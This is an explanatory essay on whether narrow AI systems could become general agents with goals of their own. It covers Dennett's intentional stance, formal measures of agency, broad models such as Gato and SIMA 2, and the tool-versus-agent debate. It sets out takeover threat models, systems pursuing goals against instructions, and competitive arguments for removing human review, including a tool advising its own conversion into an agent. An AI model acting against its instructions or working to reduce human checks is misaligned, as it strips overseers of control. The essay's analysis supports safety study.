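# Could Narrow AI Systems Become General Agents with Their Own Goals?

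## The claim, its steps and its basic terms

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that does work people need thought to do, such as translating a text or finding the quickest way across a city. For most of the field's history, engineers built each system for one kind of job, so a program that played chess could do nothing else. Some writers on AI risk think such systems could become general agents, which are programs skilled in many fields that act by themselves over long periods in pursuit of goals nobody gave them. In their view, ordinary training, competition between companies, or a process like natural selection among AI systems could produce this change without anyone intending it.

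The claim runs together five changes, and it is easier to judge once they stand apart:

1. A system that could do one thing comes to do many, including things it never practised.
2. It comes to act, where before it only answered.
3. It acquires a goal, so that its actions in different situations lead towards the same outcome.
4. The goal is its own: no designer or user chose it, and the system pursues it even against instructions.
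5. The goal is stable enough and broad enough that staying in existence and gathering resources become useful means to it.

Any of these steps can fail while others hold. A share-trading program can act all day without supervision and still be narrow. A chatbot can discuss law, cookery and physics but do nothing except answer. A cleaning robot that heads for its charger when its battery runs low has a goal, but one that its makers chose. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), as part of a longer list of what a sudden AI takeover would require, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that it is far from obvious that capable systems naturally become agents, or that their values change radically as they grow.

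Splitting the claim into steps also shows how much its probability depends on each one. Someone who gives each of the five steps a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole claim 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With 0.5 per step, the result is about 0.03. Each probability has to take the earlier steps into account because the steps may share causes. For example, training a system on long tasks might produce both action and a goal, in which case a system that acts is more likely to have a goal too.

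### Narrow and general, tool and agent, goal

A narrow system performs well only on one task or a small family of tasks, while a general system performs well across many unlike tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. The difference is one of degree and depends on the variety of tasks, so a route planner is still narrow even if it has maps of every country.

A tool returns an answer or a plan and leaves the action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, made this distinction prominent in the debate on AI risk. Whether a program is a tool or an agent depends partly on how people connect it to the world. A route planner on a phone is a tool, but the same code becomes part of an agent when it steers a driverless van.

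A goal is an outcome that guides a system's choice of actions across different situations. A ball in a bowl always ends up at the bottom, but it will not go round an obstacle to get there, so the bottom is not its goal in this sense. A goal also differs from a training objective, which is the quantity, such as a count of errors or a score, that training improves. The trained system may aim at that quantity, at something else or at nothing.

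### How training and selection shape a system

The behaviour of a neural network depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a network by gradient descent, engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is wrong. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. This step is written $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program adjusts the same network at every step, and it calculates each change instead of guessing. The engineers set the criterion for training when they choose the loss and the examples, but they do not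 choose what goes on inside the network. Some researchers suspect that training can produce learned optimisers, which are networks that themselves search among options by some internal criterion.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks for which nobody can supply the right answer but someone can score the result. The system tries actions, a scoring rule returns a reward, and the training program makes the better-rewarded actions more likely in similar circumstances. A system's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network and the adjustment is itself a gradient step, so the two methods overlap. Reinforcement learning is distinct because the variation comes from the system's own trial actions, which also determine what data it will learn from next. The designers still set the criterion, either by writing the scoring rule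 or by choosing the people or programs that give the reward.

Natural selection requires a population whose members leave copies with small heritable differences, some of which affect how many further copies are made. If a variant makes up a share $p$ of the population and leaves $w$ copies per member, while the average is $\bar{w}$, its share in the next generation is $p\,w/\bar{w}$, so variants that leave more copies than average spread. The differences arise without regard to their effects, and nobody has to set a criterion for which ones spread, though people can, as dog breeders do. For AI systems, controlled breeding means that people set the criteria and decide which systems to copy, while uncontrolled selection means that systems spread or vanish without any such decision.

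A criterion can also shape a system that never receives it. In *Artificial Id*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Shkolnikov (2026) simulated a body moving in a dish, controlled by a program with twenty parameters. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the body. No controller received a reward or a description of the task. In one version of the dish, the share of time the body spent near food rose from 0.034 to between 0.684 and 0.856. Shkolnikov grants that survival served as a criterion for the population, and he tied survival to food himself. The experiment is therefore evidence that useful steering can arise without a reward signal to the learner, but not that it can arise without any pressure towards some outcome.

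### When it is right to ascribe a goal

People say that a thermostat wants the room warm and that water wants to run downhill. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposed a way to tell when such talk is justified. He described three strategies for predicting what an object will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the object's material make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that the object will do what it was designed to do, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has springs or a battery. Taking the intentional stance means treating the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's thesis is that having beliefs and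 desires consists entirely in being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance yields predictions that we could not get in any other practical way. An obvious objection is that the stance works on everything, since even a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants above all to stay where it is. Dennett answers that attributing this desire to the lectern adds nothing, because we already knew that it would not move and made up the desire to fit.

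That answer seems to make goals depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement without ascribing any desires to him. Dennett replied that they would still miss something real. Countless different movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, and only someone who sees the broker as wanting the shares can see what those movements have in common. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts behavior is an objective matter.

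Treating a system as an agent can work to a degree, so the question of whether the system has a goal often has no yes or no answer. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, warned in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is unfair to reject them because they don't give a verdict in every conceivable case. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on what Dennett's view means for AI safety, recommends dropping the debate over whether future systems will "be agents" and asking how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one.

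### Two formal tests

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into an experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of just the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any plug, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten and otherwise in the left. Because the mouse can slip, it ends up where it meant to go only three times out of four. If it aims for the right-hand square, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Aiming right now succeeds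 with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left. This switch shows that the mouse's choice is a decision. To find out what the decision is for, the experimenter stops each variable from affecting later ones. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in how it slides, which shows that position was only a means to getting cheese.

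Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. Kenton and colleagues classify most policies produced by reinforcement learning as non-agents, because a policy is frozen after training and will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. They classify the policy together with its training process as an agent, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy. They also accept that the choice of variables in the model affects which ones are classified as decisions or goals.

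MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes or no with a number. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and their measure is how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they allow every level of competence. The model of a system that pursues $U$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]}$, where $\beta = 0$ gives random choice and a large $\beta$ near-perfect choice. For a single decision among $n$ options the score is

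$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\right] - \log \tfrac{1}{n}.$$

For example, suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also predicts 80 per cent, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

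The measure treats success as evidence that a system is aiming at an outcome, so success at an easy task counts for less. In a small simulated grid, the best policy scored 37.8 when its target was one square, but 16.8 when any of three squares would do. A system also scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. The score depends heavily on which outcomes researchers think to measure, and it covers only the circumstances in which they observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit the system's behavior.

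### A thermostat, a route planner, a chess engine and a language model

MacDermott and colleagues calculated scores only for very small worlds, so what follows about their measure is inference from its definition.

Dennett called the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. One can credit it with half a dozen beliefs about a room and a boiler, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank, so nothing in it is really about heat. Each added ability, such as seeing people shiver, buying fuel or checking for draughts, would make it harder to reinterpret the device as regulating something else. The ordinary thermostat fails the test of Kenton and colleagues, because if its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would go on switching the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently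 had they known about the cooler. The thermostat does well on the predictive measure, because assuming that it aims for 20 degrees predicts every click of the switch. It would do well even with the cooler installed, since the measure gives the same score for reliably defeating an aim as for reliably achieving it.

A route planner behaves as if it wanted the shortest journey, and that description predicts its output well. But if drivers began to turn left whenever it told them to turn right, it would still print the same directions, because it has no information about how drivers respond to them. It looks more like an agent if we model travel times as the link between route and arrival, because it does respond to new traffic data. The predictive measure depends heavily on how the output affects the world. The planner's score for journey time is zero if nobody reads the directions, but could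 be close to the maximum in a driverless van that follows them.

The intentional stance is indispensable for predicting a chess engine's moves. Dennett observed that a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and assuming that the opponent wants to win picks those out. The engine's choices serve one outcome across a vast range of positions. But if the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, a finished engine would keep trying to checkmate its opponent until someone altered or retrained it. Its goal is also limited to the game. Assuming that it had a preference about the computer's electricity supply would not help anyone predict its moves.

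A language model is a neural network that produces text, and developers turn it into an agent by letting it call software tools and read the results. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated research in cosmology, describes each action of such a system as a draw from $\pi(\cdot \mid G, T, C)$, where $G$ is a high-level goal, $T$ is the tools and $C$ is the context so far. The weights usually stay fixed during the work, as they do in other frozen policies that fail the adaptation test, but the system's behaviour can still change. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), a language-model agent edits database records, looks for changes that it did not make, and keeps a written list of rules about what causes what. When the effects of its edits change, it can add, refine or retire rules. This is the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues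 have in mind, at least while the agent can experiment. Afterwards it answers questions from the finished list and, like the thermostat, no longer adapts.

MacDermott and colleagues note that using the predictive measure to score a language model on the text it produces would reveal little, because any deterministic system counts as perfectly directed towards its own actions. One has to score the model on effects instead, such as the state of the files it was working on. The variables must also include the user's instruction, because the outcome the model works towards changes with it.

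### A goal and its own goal

That last point is the difference between having a goal and having a goal of one's own. Shkolnikov describes how the software around today's language-model agents supplies the objective, checks the result and determines when to retry or stop. Such an agent can pursue an outcome very persistently, but the outcome comes from outside the agent, and a different instruction would make it pursue a different one.

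For this claim, a goal is a system's own if no designer or user set it and the system pursues it even when it conflicts with instructions. A computer virus that resists deletion fails the first condition because its author designed it to resist. A chatbot's unintended habit of giving long answers fails the second if the chatbot gives short ones on request. To test for the second condition in the terms of MacDermott and colleagues, one would look for a utility function that omits the instruction but still predicts what the system does when the instruction conflicts with that function. Showing that nobody put the goal there requires knowing the system's history as well as its behaviour.

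The claim does not require a machine to be conscious. Neither formal test includes a variable for experience, and a chess engine wins or loses in the same way whether or not it is conscious. Some philosophers hold that a machine can only borrow its purposes from the people who make or use it. The claim does not depend on whether they are right, because a system that reliably works against its instructions poses the same practical problem either way.

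Having a goal of its own is not enough to make a system seek survival and resources. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critical review of the argument that AI threatens human existence, points out that people use "goal-directedness" for very different things. The term can describe anything from a thermostat to a system that always does whatever best serves a single utility function. The latter would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Much of the range between these extremes consists of systems that push towards an outcome without looking for every means to it. Grace imagines a household robot that keeps a house tidy through a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The robot would not search for new ways to keep the house tidy, and it might not tidy an unfamiliar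 building at all.

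## How specialised systems gain breadth

The first step of the claim is that a system built for one task comes to do many. In the simplest version, a narrow system would pick up other abilities as people kept improving it at its own task. The longest record for testing this comes from chess.

### Getting better at one game

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the human world champion in 1997, and chess programs went on improving for two decades afterwards. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the strongest of them worked. Stockfish, which won a leading computer championship in 2016, represented each position as a list of features that people had devised, such as pawn structure and the safety of the king. It then gave the position a score

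$$v(s,w)=\phi(s)^\top w,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features of position $s$ and $w$ holds a weight for each one. In other words, Stockfish multiplied every feature by its weight and added up the results. A search compared possible continuations in this way, at about 70 million positions a second.

Developers could improve a chess program's evaluation of positions by adding features, tuning the weights or speeding up the search. But its only input was a chess position and its only output was a move, so none of these changes could have made it able to play draughts. Silver and colleagues remark that such engines do not carry over to other problems without significant human effort. Eric Drexler, who thinks many narrow AI services could together do the work of one general system, expects future programs to be limited in the same way. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his report gives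 the example of a superhuman translation program that would still only translate.

However, people wrote Stockfish's features by hand, so it arguably never had a chance to learn anything general. A neural network that works out its own features might learn something general.

### One learning method, a new network for each game

The game programs of Google DeepMind, an AI company, are a test of that objection. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. A successor learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

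For each position, AlphaZero's network gives a probability $p$ for every move and an estimate $v$ of the final result. A search uses these to explore likely continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, $\pi$. When the game ends with result $z$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to lower

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong estimates of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produces, and the third keeps the weights $\theta$ small. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess, so Silver and colleagues could use it for all three games with almost identical settings. Trained on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and the champion shogi program after less than two.

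Yet they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights every time. What the networks learned did not carry over between games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, reports that a network trained on shogi or chess cannot play Go well.

MuZero made the method more general still. AlphaZero needed a programmer to supply the rules, whereas MuZero learns to predict those consequences of its moves that matter for planning. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and beat the previous best method on 42 of 57 Atari video games. It did badly on a few, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to do a great deal before earning any points. MuZero scored 0 on that game, against 4,753 for human testers.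 Here too, people had to train the system separately for each game, so the generality lay in the learning method.

A network that has mastered one game might still have a head start on the next. Researchers call this transfer, and Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They trained AlphaZero-style networks for 20 hours each on various board games, then moved the weights to a different game, matching up inputs and outputs with similar meanings. They played each transferred network against one trained from scratch on that game.

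Without further training, the transferred networks usually won close to 0 per cent of their games. The main exception was a network trained on Minishogi, which is shogi on a smaller board. It won 97 per cent of its games at full shogi. Games are quicker on a smaller board, so this network had probably had more practice at nearly the same game. Another 20 hours of training on the new game often helped. But some networks first trained on Diagonal Hex, which counts only diagonal connections, still lost heavily at ordinary Hex, which doesn't count them, even though they had trained for twice as long in total as their opponents. Their earlier training had left them worse off than starting from random weights would have.

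### Many tasks in one network

If learning one game does not prepare a network for others, the obvious alternative is to train it on many. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduces XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that can generate a vast number of games. A program lays out the landscape and objects, chooses the other players, and assembles a goal from simple conditions such as "hold a purple sphere" or "see the opponent". The agent receives its goal at the start and earns reward for as long as the conditions hold.

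After training on about 700,000 XLand games, the agent could play some it had never seen, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. It earned at least some reward in every test game that a human could solve, though an agent can do that and still play poorly. Its speed at learning new games is a better measure of the value of breadth. About 30 minutes of extra training on an unfamiliar game could raise its score dramatically, while an agent trained from scratch often failed completely. But every XLand game has the same controls, the same physics and objects of only four shapes, so a "new" game was a new combination of familiar parts.

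Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one network, Gato, on tasks with much less in common. Gato learned 604 tasks with a single set of weights, and could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. The researchers converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence, and trained the network to predict the text and actions in it. For most of the control tasks, the examples were recordings of specialist systems, each trained by reinforcement learning on its own environment. The specialists stayed narrow, while Gato, a new network, learned from their recordings. On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato's score was at least halfway between a random player's and the specialist's.

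To test whether Gato's training helped with new tasks, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of it, then gave a smaller version of the network a limited number of demonstrations of each. On two of them, swinging up a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job, earlier training on all the other tasks gave the best results. On the third, collecting apples in a simulated maze, earlier training on other mazes was enough. On the fourth, Atari boxing, a network that started from random weights did better than any with earlier training, perhaps because the game looks unlike everything else in the data.

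The clearest success was with the real robot arm. Gato's earlier training examples all showed the arm stacking a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded at the new task 60 per cent of the time. A network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

### A narrow objective on broad data

Language models became broad in a less obvious way, because their basic training has only one task. The model reads a piece of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a text of $n$ tokens is

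$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

so it pays a penalty of $-\log p$ each time, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

Predicting the next token is a narrow objective, but doing it well requires different knowledge and skills for different texts. A model that knows some geography will predict better after "The capital of Peru is". One that can add will do better after "347 + 285 =", and one that understands French will do better on the English half of a French-English document. Towards the end of a detective story, it helps to have kept track of who was in the house.

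Suppose a model that cannot add reaches a sum and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Its penalty for the next digit is 2.30. If it could add and gave the right digit a probability of 0.99, the penalty would be 0.01. If such a digit appears once in 100,000 tokens, learning to add would reduce the average penalty by only about 0.00002. But training favours whatever reduces the average penalty, however slightly. Once the model has learned the most common patterns, such as spelling and grammar, more of the remaining penalty comes from places where it lacks a rarer skill.

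The model could also reduce its loss by memorising answers, but there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and even a huge collection of text contains only some of those sums. Memorised answers take up room in the weights and don't help with sums missing from the training text, whereas a method for adding works on all of them. The objective therefore rewards finding the method, although gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it.

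In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on arithmetic. Given a few worked examples in its input, it got every two-digit addition right and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so the model was not simply recalling answers. A version with 13 billion weights got only about half of the two-digit sums right, so the skill depended on size as well as on data. GPT-3's errors on longer numbers also show that it had not learned a fully reliable method.

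### Joining language to action

Predicting text rewards only skills that leave traces in text. Google DeepMind's work on agents that play video games shows how much this leaves out. Its first SIMA agent, from 2024, followed short instructions such as "go to the campfire" in a range of games, but it was limited to the vocabulary in its training and did poorly in unfamiliar situations. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the next version, built on Gemini, a language model that can also take in images. Without training on game controls, the small Gemini model the team started from succeeded at 3.2 per cent of tasks, and a larger version at 7.0 per cent. The team then trained the small model on recordings of people playing, mixed with ordinary Gemini data, and afterwards with reinforcement learning.

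SIMA 2 could then do things that neither kind of training had produced alone. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English. The team also tested SIMA 2 and the first SIMA on two games that neither had trained on, *Minecraft* and the Viking survival game *ASKA*. Of 50 kinds of task in *Minecraft*, the first SIMA completed two at least some of the time, and SIMA 2 completed 26. People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19 per cent of a sample of *Minecraft* tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of *ASKA* tasks. The SIMA Team thinks its agent is approaching that level, but warns against a direct comparison. People failed because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly, and people learned how a game worked within two or three tasks.

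SIMA 2 also improved with practice. Gemini scored videos of the agent's attempts at a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA* from 0 to 100, and the team trained the agent on the results. Over several rounds, its scores passed 50, the threshold for success, across the whole set. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a system broadening itself, but it relied on a second model already broad enough to judge the attempts.

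After the specialised training, the agent scored 8 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15 per cent lower on mathematics and almost 20 per cent lower on science. The team calls these losses minor, but they show that training for one kind of work can make a broad system narrower, even when the original data is mixed in to prevent this.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Specialised and general systems can be compared on similar problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems had together scored 28 out of 42 points on the contest's six problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof, which uses AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the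 two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the contest allows.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini scored 35, the minimum for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit, and the Olympiad's own graders marked them. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental language model, whose proofs three former medallists graded. Both systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth.

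The gain in marks was modest, at one extra problem on a different exam paper, but Google DeepMind had switched to a different kind of system, one that could already do many other things. AlphaProof itself had not learned to read English or solve combinatorics problems. The new system's skill at mathematics did not come from breadth alone, because Google DeepMind had trained it further on multi-step reasoning and given it a collection of worked solutions. The specialised approach had also relied on a general system in 2024, when a Gemini model translated problems written in ordinary language into formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on.

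### What breadth depends on

Variety in training matters most, but a large collection of tasks is not enough by itself. In XLand, reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks failed to produce a broadly capable agent. Stooke and colleagues had to keep generating new tasks matched to their agents' current abilities, presumably because an agent learns little from tasks far too easy or too hard for it.

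The tasks also need to share something the network can reuse. Small-board and large-board shogi have almost everything in common, but boxing on an Atari screen shared too little with Gato's other tasks for training on them to help. Hex and its diagonal variant look alike but reward opposite connections, which may be why learning one hurt performance on the other. Language is useful because people describe nearly everything in the same words and grammar, so a model can apply what it learned from one subject to another.

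Finally, the network needs enough capacity to hold many skills at once. Reed and colleagues trained Gato at three sizes, from 79 million to 1.2 billion weights, and the larger networks did better after the same amount of data. They also trained a network of the largest size on Atari games alone, and it beat the average human at 44 games, whereas Gato did so at 23. Gato spent only about a tenth of its training on those games, which may explain part of the gap, but the researchers expect a larger Gato to narrow it.

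Engineers made general systems by training new networks on broad data, and then gave them work that narrow systems used to do. The usual picture of a narrow system growing into a general one is therefore misleading. A translation service can switch from a narrow system to a general one overnight if the company replaces the program behind it. Users might notice only that the translations have improved.

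A system can look narrow without being so. A shop may use a language model only to answer questions about deliveries, but the model still has whatever it learned about chemistry or programming. Further training on a single narrow task can even change how such a model behaves in unrelated areas. This could not happen to a chess engine, which has no behaviour outside chess.

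## From tools to agents through design and competition

A system can have broad abilities without being an agent. The most straightforward way for it to become one is for people to turn it into one on purpose, because a system that does a job is often worth more than one that explains how to do it. Writers on AI risk have disagreed since at least 2012 about how strong that incentive is and whether people would resist it.

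### Tools as the default

GiveWell, Karnofsky's organisation, kept receiving requests to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that the institute simply assumed such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the user free to ignore it. He described tools and agents as two-step programs with the same first step:

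1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D.
2. In a tool, show A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. In an agent, carry out A.

When a program scores possible actions in one step and carries one out in another, programmers can replace the second step with an instruction to display the results. Karnofsky thought this was possible for nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by speaking its answers, could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores. He concluded that we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. He also expected tools to be much safer, since neither scoring actions nor displaying them gives the program any reason to deceive its user. He was less confident that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions as a separate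 step before carrying one out.

Some people told Karnofsky that even a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that the tool could take its data as fixed and print a request for more when that would help. People could let it collect certain kinds of data by itself once experience had shown that this was safe. Others told him that rival teams would build agents to gain power quickly. He did not rule this out, but he thought anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security against such people.

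Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, disputed the premise about software in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that most code acts without human approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. People overestimate the share of software that makes suggestions because that is the software they see. Programmers generally leave people out when human advice is not worth the trouble of getting.

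Yudkowsky also thought it would be hard to present a plan so that a person could judge it. If Deep Blue recommended moving a pawn, its full justification would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning program recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. A user who has to take the answer on trust still formally makes the final decision, but can't evaluate the recommendation behind it.

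### What a person in the loop costs

Automation often starts with a program that only gives advice. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that he first writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He made many errors while learning to do this safely, and the results still surprise him.

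The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition pushes everyone in this direction. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes up a fraction $h$ of the total time and the rest becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}.$$

Suppose human review takes half the time needed to complete a task. Making the machine's part ten times faster would make the whole task 1.82 times as fast, and making it a hundred times faster would make the whole task 1.98 times as fast. Speeding up the machine alone can't make the task more than twice as fast.

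The pressure to drop human checks grows as programs get faster. If a program works for 55 minutes and a person then checks the result for five, dropping the check saves only a twelfth of the time. If a better program needs five minutes, dropping the check doubles the speed. If it needs only 30 seconds, the process runs eleven times as fast without the check.

This applies when every decision has to wait for a reviewer. A company can handle more cases overall by hiring more reviewers or checking only one case in ten, but each checked case still waits. How much the delay matters depends on the work. Human checks would make high-frequency trading impossible, because its programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. An hour's review of a new drug design adds almost nothing to the years a clinical trial takes.

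People who use an AI tool can also make its results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which each player uses a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, the programs were so good that games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

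Gwern gives an example of a company turning a tool into an agent. YouTube's recommendation system used to predict which video a user would watch next. The company then applied reinforcement learning, so that the system accounted for how a recommendation affected later viewing. The lead researcher called this the largest single improvement at YouTube in two years, and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar material as the old one had.

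Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. He also mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system went wrong and lost money faster than people could find the fault. But he claims that such considerations have to withstand constant pressure to adopt agents.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that systems able to act will be better at working things out. A learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a component fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find that temperature to within one degree. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need on the order of a thousand tests. If it starts at 500 degrees, moves to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, it needs ten. More generally, Gwern cites a result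 that, for simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from around $1/\varepsilon$ to around $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Some skills are almost impossible to learn from data that someone else has collected. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because gripping takes a long series of precise movements. A system that can try its best guess, see what happens and try again will learn to grip. Data from experts is limited in another way, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and a system trained only on their behaviour never sees what to do after one. Gwern notes that Go programs trained on human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no person would play them.

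He also counts choices inside the computation as actions. Many neural networks learn which parts of their input to focus on, and some learn how long to keep working on a problem. These choices improve performance, but they don't give a system any power outside the computer. A network that spends longer on a difficult sentence still only returns a translation. Even AlphaGo's self-play, which took it from professional to superhuman strength, happened on simulated boards. The argument is strongest where a system can only get the information it needs by intervening in the world, as in a laboratory. Karnofsky's tool could list experiments for people to carry out, but waiting for them would again cause delays.

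Gwern offers a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. If $V(\pi)$ is the value of following policy $\pi$, then

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi),$$

because the set of policies on the left includes the whole set on the right.

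The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern himself adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time to make up for what it loses while exploring. Say a tool earns $10 a day, while an agent earns $5 a day during 20 days of experiments and $11 a day afterwards. The agent is $100 behind when the experiments end and needs another 100 days to catch up. Over a 60-day project, the tool earns $600 and the agent $540.

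Training may also fail to find the best policy in the larger set, just as extra practice at Diagonal Hex left some networks worse at ordinary Hex. The proof also assumes that $V$ is the right measure. If $V$ counts a trading system's ordinary profits but leaves out the small chance of ruin, the agent with the higher score could be the worse one to own. So the proof shows only that the freedom to act never hurts a system that uses it perfectly, not that companies will do better with agents.

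### A tool that recommends its own conversion

Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that the push towards agency could come from a tool's own advice. Suppose someone asks a powerful planning program for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the program itself, which may be the most capable of them. For many goals, then, the best plan is to have the program pursue the goal directly instead of advising. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated series of steps that ends with the software running as part of an agent, or could leave people constantly consulting the program and always doing what it recommends.

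The argument requires a search wide enough to include plans that involve the program's own software but, despite the title, does not require the tool to want anything. Google Maps compares only routes, so it could never arrive at such a plan. A general system asked how to run a warehouse could easily propose automating the decisions, as a human consultant might.

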